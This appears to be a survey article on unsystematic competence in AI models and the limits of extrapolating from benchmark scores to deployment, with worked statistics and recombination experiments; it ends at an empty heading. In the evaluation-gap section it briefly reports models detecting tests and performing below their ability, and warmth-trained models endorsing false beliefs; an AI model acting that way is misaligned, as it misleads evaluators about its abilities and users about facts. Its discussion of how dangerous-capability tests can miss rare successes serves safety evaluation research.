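# Unsystematic competence in AI models and the limits of extrapolating from benchmarks to deployment

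## What a test score is supposed to show, and what systematic skill is

Unsystematic competence is skill that holds for some combinations of familiar elements and fails for others, with no simple rule to tell which. It matters for AI safety because developers, governments and users base most of their beliefs about an AI model's abilities on tests, and a test covers only a small sample of cases. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators use to score and compare models. Each separately scored question or task is an item. People mostly care about the results as evidence of how the model will perform in deployment, where real users and organisations give it inputs that its testers did not choose.

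Extrapolation is the step from tested items to untested ones, and people extrapolate from both passes and failures. If a model passes a set of questions on contract law, a law firm expects it to cope with the firm's own contracts. If a model fails a set of laboratory-planning tasks, its developer may conclude that it could not help anyone make a biological weapon, and release it. Those tasks are an example of a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. If the law firm is wrong, some clients get bad advice, but if the developer is wrong, a model with a dangerous skill is in public use and the developer has recorded that it lacks that skill.

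Scores alone are not enough to establish how far such a conclusion extends. Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that success on a legal benchmark fits several descriptions of the underlying skill. The skill could be general legal reasoning, the ability to answer legal questions about a supplied text, or only the ability to recognize patterns in questions from familiar sources. These descriptions all predict success on the test items, but their predictions differ when a lawyer asks for a memo that needs current authorities and a live search. More items of the same kind may not help, since every description predicts success on those as well. Reynolds takes the problem from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who observed that all the emeralds examined so far fit both the rule "emeralds are green" and a contrived rule under which emeralds first examined after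 some future date are blue. Background knowledge helps people choose between such rules, and they have a great deal of it about human test-takers.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

A student who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one example exposes the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) bases a general account of exams on this kind of consistent error. A concept could be misunderstood in countless ways, but people misunderstand it in only a few, and an examiner who knows those few can write questions that catch each one.

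In their formal version, X is the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept. An interpretation is a function f that marks each string in X as a valid or invalid use of the concept, and f* is the correct interpretation. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that humans can hold. A "keystone" set S is a minimal set of questions such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S is identical to f*. A person who answers every question in S correctly has therefore understood the concept and doesn't need to be tested on the rest of X.

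The proof depends entirely on F_h. If F_l is the set of interpretations that language models can hold, the same exam is valid for models as long as F_l contains nothing outside F_h. If a model can go wrong in ways no human does, it may agree with f* on every keystone question and differ from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a "potemkin", after the sham villages. They tested for potemkins by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Where the definition was right, they still failed about 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the rates should not be read as current, but the logical point does not depend on them.

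Some extrapolation from test scores is still justified. As Mancoridis and colleagues note, a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another random sample from the same source. That inference doesn't extend to a law firm's work, because the work isn't a random sample of exam questions.

Users tend to judge a model's abilities much as they judge other people's. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of whether people who saw a model's answer to one question revised their estimate of how likely it was to answer another correctly. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. When they did, the changes were consistent enough for a small language model to learn to predict them. When mistakes had serious consequences, the more capable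 models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because limited experience with a model left people overconfident.

An invented case from the same paper shows how that can happen. Two models answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn earlier. Users soon see that the weaker model can only do arithmetic, so they give it nothing else and get no errors. They see the stronger model succeed at multivariable calculus, so they give it all their mathematics questions. If a third of those questions are single-variable calculus, a third of the answers are wrong, which makes the stronger model worse in use even though it is at least as good as the weaker one on every individual question.

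The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* says that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI systems. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) goes further, arguing that human intuitions about how AI behaviour carries over from task to task are badly wrong because models lack the abilities that produce the human pattern, such as monitoring one's own performance. Both claims are sweeping, and the survey by Vafa and colleagues supports only a narrower one, that people's guesses are orderly but sometimes fit the models poorly.

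### Systematicity and the punctate mind

The human regularity that makes exams work is closely related to an idea in the philosophy of mind called systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn gave this name to the way human abilities come in related groups. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) gives the example that whoever understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used systematicity as evidence against connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple linked units. Such networks were the ancestors of today's neural networks.

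Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by contrasting knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A traveller who has memorised the sentence for "Ann introduced Bill" may have no idea how to say that Bill introduced Claire, because each line of a phrase book can be learned without the others. Native speakers never have this problem. Fodor and Pylyshyn called a mind "punctate" if its abilities were separate in this way. They held that no such minds exist, and that this is not a coincidence.

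Their explanation was that thoughts have parts. Suppose a mind represents Ann's introduction as I(a, b, c), where I is the relation "introduced" and a, b and c are the names in its three slots. That mind already has everything it needs to represent I(b, c, a). A connectionist network can have a pattern of activity for the whole sentence without having one for "Ann" that it could use elsewhere, so handling one arrangement of the names doesn't guarantee that it can handle another.

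Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied a network could behave systematically. They illustrate this with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four would handle the language perfectly but wouldn't explain why all four are there. The original debate was about explaining minds, but the point also applies to testing. Suppose an evaluator tries three of the sentences and the system gets them all right. If the system uses a rule over a, b and R, it will get the fourth right too, but if it uses a list, the fourth may be missing. The three correct answers look the same in either case, so the evaluator can't tell from them whether the system can handle the fourth.

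In testing, systematicity means that whoever can handle one combination of elements can also handle other combinations of the same elements. The elements can be skills as well as words. A programmer who can sort dates and read a spreadsheet can normally sort the dates in a spreadsheet, so an employer who has seen both skills would not think to test them together.

### Unsystematic competence is not jaggedness

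A model can fall well short of systematic skill without relying only on memorized responses. It may handle most combinations of what it knows but fail on scattered others that look no harder. Even infrequent failures can undermine extrapolation from test results, because evaluators can't identify a boundary around the cases where the model fails.

Writers on AI often call something like this "jagged". *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence* (O'Toole, 2026) traces the term to a 2023 paper and to the researcher Andrej Karpathy's 2024 phrase "jagged intelligence". The 2023 paper described a "jagged technological frontier", with some tasks inside AI's reach and others, seemingly no harder, outside it. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) gives the most careful definition of jaggedness, as unevenness across domains or tasks,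 measured against the human pattern. Morris and colleagues observe that humans are uneven too, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people counts as smooth. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* also defines the frontier relative to human performance.

Jaggedness in this sense and unsystematic competence can each occur without the other. A model that solves every algebra problem and fails every question about contracts is extremely jagged, but an evaluator could predict its results from a handful of items in each domain. Suppose instead that a model solves 80% of the items in every domain, with its failures scattered at random within each. Nobody could predict whether it will solve the next problem, yet its profile is flat and it would score zero on the jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues propose, provided that people also do equally well across those domains.

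Morris and colleagues remark that if the frontier were smooth, one could extrapolate capabilities fairly easily. This is true when estimating a model's level in one domain from its level in others, but not when predicting its performance within a domain where the average hides gaps.

Researchers often use "jagged" more loosely than this. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) applies the word to local patchiness, in which similar-looking prompts fall into "pockets" of competence or "holes" of error, and a small change of phrasing or format can flip the result. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) uses "jagged competence" to mean strong performance combined with failures on particular inputs. Both meanings are close to unsystematic competence, so evidence about "jaggedness" can bear on either question, depending on whether the researchers compared whole domains or neighbouring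 items.

### The evaluation gap and its several causes

Governments have taken up the general concern that test results do not carry over well to real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evaluation gap": performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI site, consensus is emerging across jurisdictions that the gap exists. The post relies on the same safety report, so it shows agreement more than it adds independent evidence.

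Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. Many benchmarks do not measure the skill in their title, for instance because multiple-choice questions let models use shortcuts to reach the answer. Scores can also miss harms that appear only in use. In one study they cite, models with extra training to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Testers also cannot foresee every use. Unsystematic competence is another proposed cause, and three others are easy to confuse with it.

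Contamination means that test items, or close copies, were in the model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. The Yale Review notes that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

Evaluation awareness means a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from deployment more often, and that some models in experiments have performed below their ability.

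Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases in the test and the mix in use. A model that gets 95% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones right will score 90.5% on a test with one hard case in ten, and 68% in a job where six in ten cases are hard.

These problems are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. Fresh items deal with contamination. Tests that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary use would deal with evaluation awareness. Someone who knows the share of hard cases in the job can correct for the shift with the arithmetic above. None of these remedies removes unsystematic competence. Together they make the average accurate, but there is still no category like "hard" that separates the combinations that will fail from those that won't.

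The possible causes of a single result can be impossible to tell apart. Bengio and colleagues warn that performance depends heavily on the particular test examples and the prompt, which makes it difficult to show with confidence that a model cannot do something dangerous. Patchy skill would produce that dependence, but so would a badly worded prompt given to a model whose skill is perfectly systematic. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the distinction between performance and competence to make the corresponding point that a model can succeed at a task through memory or shallow cues, and can fail because of obstacles that have nothing to do with the skill.

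### A matter of degree

Systematicity is a matter of degree in both people and models. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that thought in general is systematic, but within language they attributed systematicity to the mastery of syntax, not vocabulary. They wrote that vocabulary really is learned piecemeal, as in a phrase book, so a learner can know the word "cat" and have no idea what to call a deciduous conifer. They also allowed that idioms are exceptions and that it is uncertain exactly how systematic natural languages are. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) describes a hierarchy of systematicity that Hadley proposed in 1994, whose levels differ in how freely a system can recombine its terms, and treats the strength of a model's systematicity as something to assess. Millière and Buckner note that human performance is sometimes unsystematic as well.

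How systematic a model's skill needs to be depends on the use. A drafting assistant that handles 19 of every 20 new combinations may be good enough if someone reads the drafts. The same rate of exceptions is a bigger problem for a claim that a model cannot help with a weapon, because a single combination that works could be the one that matters.

How far current models have the property is an empirical question that cannot be settled from the design of neural networks. Millière and Buckner argue that nobody can reliably predict all of a model's capabilities before training, so researchers have to study the finished model. The findings so far are mixed. The matter is disputed even for small artificial languages, where Goodale and Mascarenhas report lapses in a network trained to be systematic, as does *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025). *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) presents evidence,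 from tasks in invented languages, that models do abstract by meaning and go beyond matching surface patterns. Yet models with strong results on established benchmarks of reasoning and language struggled with those tasks, and the paper's preferred explanation is that some of those benchmarks never measured the ability.

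## The theoretical argument: what extrapolation needs

An evaluator can extrapolate from tested cases to untested ones in two ways. One is to draw the test items at random from the cases the model will handle in use, then use ordinary statistics to estimate its performance on the rest. The other is to argue that the model has a skill that both tested and untested cases depend on, so it should do about as well on the untested ones. Unsystematic competence does not undermine the first method, but it rules out the second, which most benchmarks depend on.

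### The sampling route

Pollsters can estimate how a population will vote by questioning a thousand randomly chosen voters, without a theory of why people vote as they do. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together justify the same kind of inference about a model. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The items must be drawn independently from the single distribution that the conclusion is about, and there must be enough of them. The average test score will then be close to the average over all the cases in that distribution, by the law of large numbers.

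None of these conditions concerns how the model reaches its answers, so when they hold, a test can accurately estimate the average score of a model that is about as unsystematic as a model can be. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 80% of the questions that a firm's staff will ever ask, with no pattern to which ones, and cannot answer the rest. It will score about 80% on 500 questions drawn at random from the same pool. The standard error, which measures how far such a score typically differs from the true average, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, or 1.8 percentage points here.

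The staff don't learn which fifth of their questions will fail. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* measures how large errors can be on particular inputs when the average error is low, using an artificial game in which the researcher could calculate every correct answer. Small neural networks received a series of boards and had to predict the probability of each category for the next board. Those probabilities depended on a hidden switch set by earlier boards. Over 60,000 ordinary test positions, the average error was less than a thirtieth of the study's threshold for a pass. On series that the researcher built to probe the switch, the worst predictions were off by about 0.25 in probability, the error a network would make if it had the switch in the wrong position. Some of those series contained eight neutral boards in a row. Each board is neutral with probability 1/4, so a run of eight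 starts at any given point about once in 65,000 times, which makes such runs very rare in ordinary test data.

### Why benchmarks seldom qualify

The usual statistics for benchmark scores take the sampling condition for granted. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) derives its formulas by assuming that the questions are drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population". *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the broader set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

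Error bars are a real improvement on a bare percentage, but they only cover the error from sampling questions from a super-population. That super-population consists of questions like those in the benchmark, which may be nothing like the requests users send.

Benchmarks also rarely draw their items at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 17.1% sampled even some of their items at random, and 7.0% used no other method. Another 12.3% consisted entirely of readily available data, and a further 27.0% used such data in part. The paper gives the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so good marks on it are weak evidence that a model can handle harder numbers. Even the benchmarks that sampled at random drew from a set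 of tasks that their creators had defined, which may not match what anyone uses a model for.

The wording of questions also makes extrapolation harder. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe making a test item as drawing a question and drawing a way to phrase it. Benchmark authors have some control over which questions they draw, but they normally write only one phrasing of each and have no access to the distribution of phrasings people would naturally use. Even if they chose questions perfectly at random, they would not have sampled the phrasings.

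Psychologists have long argued about this problem. Egon Brunswik insisted in 1943 that experimenters who want to generalise should apply the theory of induction to an experiment's conditions as well as its subjects. According to the Brunswik Society (2022), one standing objection is that situations are impossible, or at least difficult, to sample. AI companies can sometimes sample them from logs of real requests, but a new model has no such logs before release, and no one has a representative pool of the requests that future weapon-makers will send.

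### The ability route

Without a random sample, an evaluator needs a reason to think that performance on the tested and untested cases depends on the same thing. In human testing, that thing is an ability, and Jo and Wilson describe several formal theories of what an ability is. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. Item response theory assigns each test-taker a level of ability and each item a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on how the two compare.

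Cognitive diagnostic models come closest to addressing recombination. They represent ability as a list of separate skills, each of which a person either has or lacks. Jo and Wilson's example is the sum 3 + 4 − 1, which requires addition and subtraction. In the strict version of the model, someone who has every skill an item requires answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip on that item. Someone who lacks any of the skills can succeed only by guessing, with probability g. An examiner who knows which skills a person has can predict performance on every item that uses them, including items not yet written.

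That prediction depends on an assumption all these theories make, that errors are noise unrelated to ability and, once ability is taken into account, to errors on other items. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems violate this assumption systematically, because rephrasing, distracting details and formatting shift their answers in ways that do not average out. An unsystematic model violates it in a way that is especially hard to detect. It may pass every test of addition and subtraction separately but fail every time on one particular mixture of the two, so repeating the question doesn't remove the error. Testers who tried only other mixtures would miss it.

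Noise and item-specific failure can look different in data. NIST compares two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One set contains word problems about simple tables, and the other contains judgements about whether logical arguments are valid. Compared with the logic problems, the table problems produced more consistent results when the same question was repeated, but more variation in success from one question to another. The logic results therefore look more like noise and the table results more like skill tied to particular items, although differences in difficulty between the table questions would produce the same pattern.

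The ability route can also fail when two studies use the same label for different things. Reynolds imagines a model that answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant text, and lawyers who catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. These findings don't show that the finished memos will be sound. If the tool overlooks a controlling case on 20% of requests, and the lawyers have no instruction to search for missing cases, a fifth of the memos will be defective even though both findings are true. Reynolds suggests that a law firm may do better to use the sampling route and check finished memos on a sample of its own requests, without relying on a general claim about legal reasoning.

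Some extrapolation by ability works. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, was for years the main test of image recognition. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that when researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings also held on several other collections of images. So whatever made one model better than another on ImageNet carried over, and the ranking was a fair guide to progress in the field. Rankings are less useful to a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release, because that decision depends on what the model can do rather than on whether it beats its rivals.

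### How few combinations a test can cover

Suppose that a field involves 50 elementary skills and that a typical task needs three of them. The number of possible combinations is

50 × 49 × 48 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 19,600.

A test of 500 items, each using a different combination of skills, covers at most 2.6% of the possible combinations. If each task needs four skills, there are 230,300 combinations, and the same test covers about 0.2% of them.

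A benchmark with low coverage can still support extrapolation if its items are drawn at random or if the model is fully systematic. With 500 random items, an evaluator could estimate the model's average score over all 19,600 combinations to within a few percentage points. A poll of a thousand voters covers a much smaller share of a country. If the model were fully systematic, having the skills would guarantee being able to combine them. Seventeen items with three skills each are enough to include all 50 skills at least once, so an evaluator could use those seventeen to infer performance on the other 19,583 combinations, apart from slips.

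Testing only 2.6% of the combinations is a problem when the items are not a random sample and the skill is not systematic, because the results then give no basis for predicting performance on the rest. Even with perfect sampling, it is also a problem for claims about every combination, such as the claim that none is dangerous.

### Two models with the same score

Here, a combination is familiar to a model if the model's training included many examples like it. Model L succeeds on 98% of familiar combinations and 30% of unfamiliar ones. Model R is systematic in the sense that familiarity doesn't affect its success rate, which is 91.2% for both kinds. In the benchmark, 90% of the items are familiar, as might happen if its authors took them from public sources that also supplied training data. In deployment, only 40% of cases are familiar.

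| | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases | Score in the test | Success in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model L | 98% | 30% | 91.2% | 57.2% |
| Model R | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% |

L's test score is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 30 = 91.2%, and its success rate in use is 0.4 × 98 + 0.6 × 30 = 57.2%. On a 500-item test, each model would get 456 items right on average. The standard error is about 1.3 points for both, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 89% to 94%, far above the 57.2% that users of L would experience.

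L loses 34 points, which is the change in the share of unfamiliar cases (0.5) multiplied by the gap between its success rates on familiar and unfamiliar cases (68 points). The loss requires both factors. R loses nothing from the same change in the mix of cases, and L would lose nothing if the test had the same mix as use. A distribution shift can therefore leave the prediction accurate for one model and make it badly wrong for another with the same score.

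The total score doesn't distinguish L from R, but scoring familiar and unfamiliar items separately could. On the 50 unfamiliar items out of 500, L is expected to get 15 right and R about 46. To separate the items, however, evaluators need to know which are unfamiliar, and that depends on the training data, which outside evaluators seldom see. Even if they knew, they still wouldn't know which 30% of unfamiliar combinations L can handle.

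### When use concentrates on the weak spots

The two-model example has two kinds of case, but the same arithmetic works for any number. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) models organisations that choose AI systems by public benchmarks and then apply them to their own mix of tasks. His main result is that losses in deployment exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organisation uses the system most on the tasks the system handles worst.

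The result is easy to reconstruct. Let e be the error rate on a type of task, b the share of that type in the benchmark and u its share in use. Then

error in use − error on the benchmark = the sum, over all types of task, of (u − b) × e.

The sum is positive when the types that are more common in use than in the benchmark tend to have higher error rates. "Most use" therefore has to mean a larger share of use than of the benchmark. An organisation that spends most of its time on a system's worst tasks won't see more errors than the benchmark predicted if those tasks made up the same share of the benchmark. The formula also assumes that the error rate within each type is the same in the test and in use. Unsystematic competence can make this assumption fail, because a type called "contract questions" may contain different combinations in the two settings.

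Gans recommends that providers publish results by category, so that organisations can reweight them for their own work. That would help with Model L only if the categories happened to separate familiar from unfamiliar combinations.

Two papers by Gans, with different titles and abstracts, use the term "artificial jagged intelligence". As *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* notes, Gans has also modelled uneven reliability as a matter of gaps in what a system knows, and the "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error belong to that version. Its assumptions are very simple. Tasks lie along a line, and the correct answer varies along the line as a random, jagged curve (a Brownian path). The system knows the answer at scattered points and makes the best possible estimate in between. For a task at x, with the nearest known points at u on one side and v on the other, the expected squared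 error is

(x − u)(v − x) / (v − u).

This is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two known points. Its average over a gap of length X is X/6.

Suppose the known points fall at random, with an average of λ per unit of length. The average gap is then 1/λ, and the average error on a benchmark with one item in each gap would be 1/(6λ). If users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, the number in each gap is proportional to its length, so a gap nine units long contains nine times as many tasks as a gap one unit long. The average gap around a user's task is 2/λ, and the average error on users' tasks is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the benchmark figure. A user who can tolerate an average error somewhere between the two figures would adopt the system because of its benchmark result and be worse off.

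In this model, a larger system has more known points. Ten times as many would cut both errors tenfold, but users would still meet twice the benchmark error, because the gaps would shrink without becoming relatively more even. This assumes that the new points also fall at random. In general, the ratio of the users' error to the benchmark error is 1 + c², where c is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. Randomly placed points give c = 1. A developer who aimed new training data at the longest gaps would reduce c, and perfectly even spacing would reduce the ratio to one.

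The doubling comes from comparing one item per gap with tasks spread evenly along the line, so it should not be taken as an estimate for any real benchmark. A benchmark that drew its items evenly from the line would get the average right. The model is also optimistic in assuming that tasks have neighbours and that error grows with distance from what the system has learned. Under those assumptions, a user who could see the local error would know when to rely on the system. If competence is unsystematic, error may not follow any pattern that could guide the user in this way.

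### What a clean record can rule out

Safety decisions often depend on events that did not occur in testing. Suppose an event has probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

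The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 500 trials without the event, its rate could still be as high as 0.6%. For ten trials the approximation is too rough, and the exact bound is 26%.

If a model makes no serious errors on 500 randomly drawn requests, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that its serious error rate is below about one in 170, or 6,000 per million. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 requests without a serious error.

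The same bound applies to dangerous successes. If a model fails all 500 tasks in a dangerous capability evaluation, its success rate on tasks of that kind could still be 0.6%, and someone who made a thousand attempts at that rate could expect six successes. Six correct answers may be far from a working weapon, since every step of an operation has to succeed and each additional step lowers the overall chance of success. But rather than choosing requests at random, people who want to misuse a model can keep trying new wordings and combinations and hold on to what works, provided they can recognise it.

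Suppose the model can give dangerous help on 20 of the 19,600 combinations. A random test of 500 different combinations has about a 60% chance of missing all 20, even if the model gives dangerous help every time it is asked about one of them. The true rate, about 0.1%, is well within the bound.

Real tests usually provide weaker evidence than the bound suggests, because their items are not independent. Questions often come in groups that share a source or a template, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that accounting for these groups could more than triple the standard error. A standard error three times larger corresponds to a ninth as many independent questions. At that rate, 500 trials without the event would count as about 55, and the bound would rise from 0.6% to about 5%. The bound also assumes that the scorer would notice the event and that the trials resemble the cases of concern.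 A clean record on a convenient set of items puts no limit on the rate elsewhere unless the evaluator can argue that the same ability is involved in both.

### What the argument assumes

This argument depends on the assumption that a model's skill is specific to items or combinations. The figures for Model L are hypothetical, and nothing here is evidence that any actual model is like that, so a defender of benchmarks can accept every calculation and still trust the scores. If real models resemble Model R, a score of 91.2% carries over to unfamiliar combinations, and an evaluator can learn most of what there is to know by testing the elementary skills.

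Counting combinations can even help the defender. Fifty skills can be combined ten at a time in more than ten billion ways, too many for a developer to supply examples of each. A model that succeeded on most of a random sample of these combinations would have to be doing something more general than recalling examples it had seen.

How uneven the model's competence is also matters. If L succeeded on 90% of unfamiliar combinations instead of 30%, the same change in the mix of cases would lower its success rate by 4 points instead of 34, and few users would notice. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar combinations in real models has to be measured with tests that keep the elementary skills the same and change only how they are combined.

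## Experiments that recombine skills a model already has

In a recombination experiment, researchers first check that a model has each skill a task needs, then test whether it can use those skills together. Of the cases in which the model gets every part right, the compositionality gap is the share in which it gets the whole wrong. For example, a model may know that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that Boyne was born in 1971. If it then gives the wrong birth year for the book's author, a missing fact can't be the reason. A fully systematic model would have a gap near zero, because its only failures would be slips.

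### Two steps without any working

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, built 18 tasks of this kind. Each applies one function, f, to an input x and a second function, g, to the result, so the correct answer is g(f(x)). Some tasks chain facts, such as book to author to birth year. Others require turning a word into its opposite and translating that into Spanish, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The prompt gave ten worked examples, and ordinary models had to answer immediately. For a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, and a rough measure of its size), the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. Across the tasks, there was zero correlation between how often the model solved both parts and how often it solved the whole.

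Larger models did better, up to a point. On four of the tasks, Llama 3's gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, but the 70-billion-parameter model did as well as the largest. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, had smaller gaps than ordinary models of the same generation. The gap was 31% for DeepSeek's reasoning model and 41% for its ordinary one, and 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 49% for GPT-4o. Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that too little is public about o4-mini to say what caused the improvement.

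Gaps of 39% are too large to be explained by occasional slips, but the failures may still follow a pattern. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites research suggesting that the second step is the bottleneck. The network's lower layers find the linking item, such as Boyne, and the upper layers then have to use it to look up the answer. Many errors fit this account. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters could answer nearly all the single questions behind 20 two-step chains, but only 11 to 14 of the chains, depending on the model and the wording. They typically stopped halfway, for instance by naming "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country. If the network is running out of layers, users can avoid many failures by letting the model write down the middle step.

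The gap also depends on training. *Composition Collapse* (2026) scored combined questions only after confirming that a model could answer the separate ones. Among models that knew the separate facts equally well, success rates on the combined questions differed by more than 40 percentage points depending on the method of further training. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) used facts about 100,000 individuals. For a held-out group, models could name a person's friend and give the friend's birthday, but they usually failed when asked for "the birthday of X's friend". Tests of the separate facts alone would not have revealed either result.

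Frontier models have become much better at two-step questions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of them correctly, and 34% of the three-step questions. No model did much better than chance on four steps. The Gemini figures are a little uncertain because users cannot switch off its reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround. A wrong answer may also mean that the model didn't know one of the facts, rather than that it failed to combine them. When Greenblatt put the facts into the prompt as tables and repeated the problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on two or three steps.

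Greenblatt saw no strong pattern separating the three-step questions Gemini 3 Pro got right from those it got wrong. Gemini correctly gave the motto of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals the atomic number of selenium (34), but failed the same question with rhodium (45). This could be unsystematic competence, or Gemini may simply know the motto of Kansas, the 34th state, better than that of Utah, the 45th. Familiarity seems to matter for some models, since Claude Opus 4's score on two-step questions rose from 31% to 52% when Greenblatt kept to better-known facts.

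A result on a single question can make a model look more or less capable than it is. In January 2023, Leo Gao suggested that future models would still struggle to combine facts without writing out the steps, and proposed asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 got this right in all 128 of Greenblatt's trials. It failed all 128 trials of a question with one more step, which asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

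### Skills that work alone and fail together

A model can fail a combined task because it never properly learned one of the skills, or because it can't combine the skills it did learn. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) separates these explanations. The researchers taught small open models six operations on strings of eight digits. One operation shifts every digit one place to the left and moves the first digit to the end, so 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another swaps the digits in each pair, which turns that result into 66747328. The researchers trained a "soft prompt" for each operation, a small block of learned numbers that goes in front of the input, and left the model itself unchanged.

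The researchers tested each skill alone and then in pairs, in two ways. In the one-call test, both blocks preceded the input and the model had to produce the final string directly. In the two-call test, the model applied the first skill, and the researchers fed its output back in for the second. Success over two calls shows that the model has both skills and that the second works on the first skill's output. If errors were independent, two skills that each work 95% of the time should succeed together about 0.95 × 0.95 = 90% of the time. Average accuracy was at most 7.6% in one call, compared with 88.2% to 100% over two. These figures cover four models for the digit tasks and three for a second set of tasks that involved editing records.

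The models combined the digit skills well with older operations that had appeared beside them in training, with a median accuracy of 100%, but had trouble with unfamiliar partners. Even a new version of a familiar operation could cause this trouble. In a further experiment on two of the models, the researchers retrained each skill next to fixed partners, and median accuracy on the pairs rose to 98.0% and 95.3%. They then replaced the partners with new versions of the same operations, which a list of skills would not distinguish from the old ones. Every new version worked at least 90% of the time alone, but accuracy on the pairs fell to 12.7% and 0.5%.

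Repairs were just as narrow. Training on eight examples of a failed pair improved the pair, but the adjusted skill then typically worked alone less than a quarter of the time. Practising the original skill during the repair prevented this damage. However, repaired skills in one small model reached 10.4% accuracy with partners left out of the repair, compared with 90.4% with the partners used in it and 5.7% with no repair.

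The two-call test gives the model more computation as well as a written intermediate result, so it doesn't isolate the difficulty of combining skills. Soft prompts are also an unusual way to acquire a skill. In ordinary training, a model learns two skills in the same network, often from texts that use both, but these soft prompts were trained separately. The experiment therefore disproves the general claim that skills which work alone will work together, but it gives no estimate of how often ordinary skills fail to do so.

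Models also struggle to combine skills taught in the prompt. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open models examples of simple tasks, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping two words, along with a few examples of both at once. Adding more examples of the simple tasks lowered accuracy on the combined task, while adding more combined examples helped. The models often did only one of the simple tasks, so at least part of the failure was in recognising that the question called for both.

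### The dispute over meta-learning for compositionality

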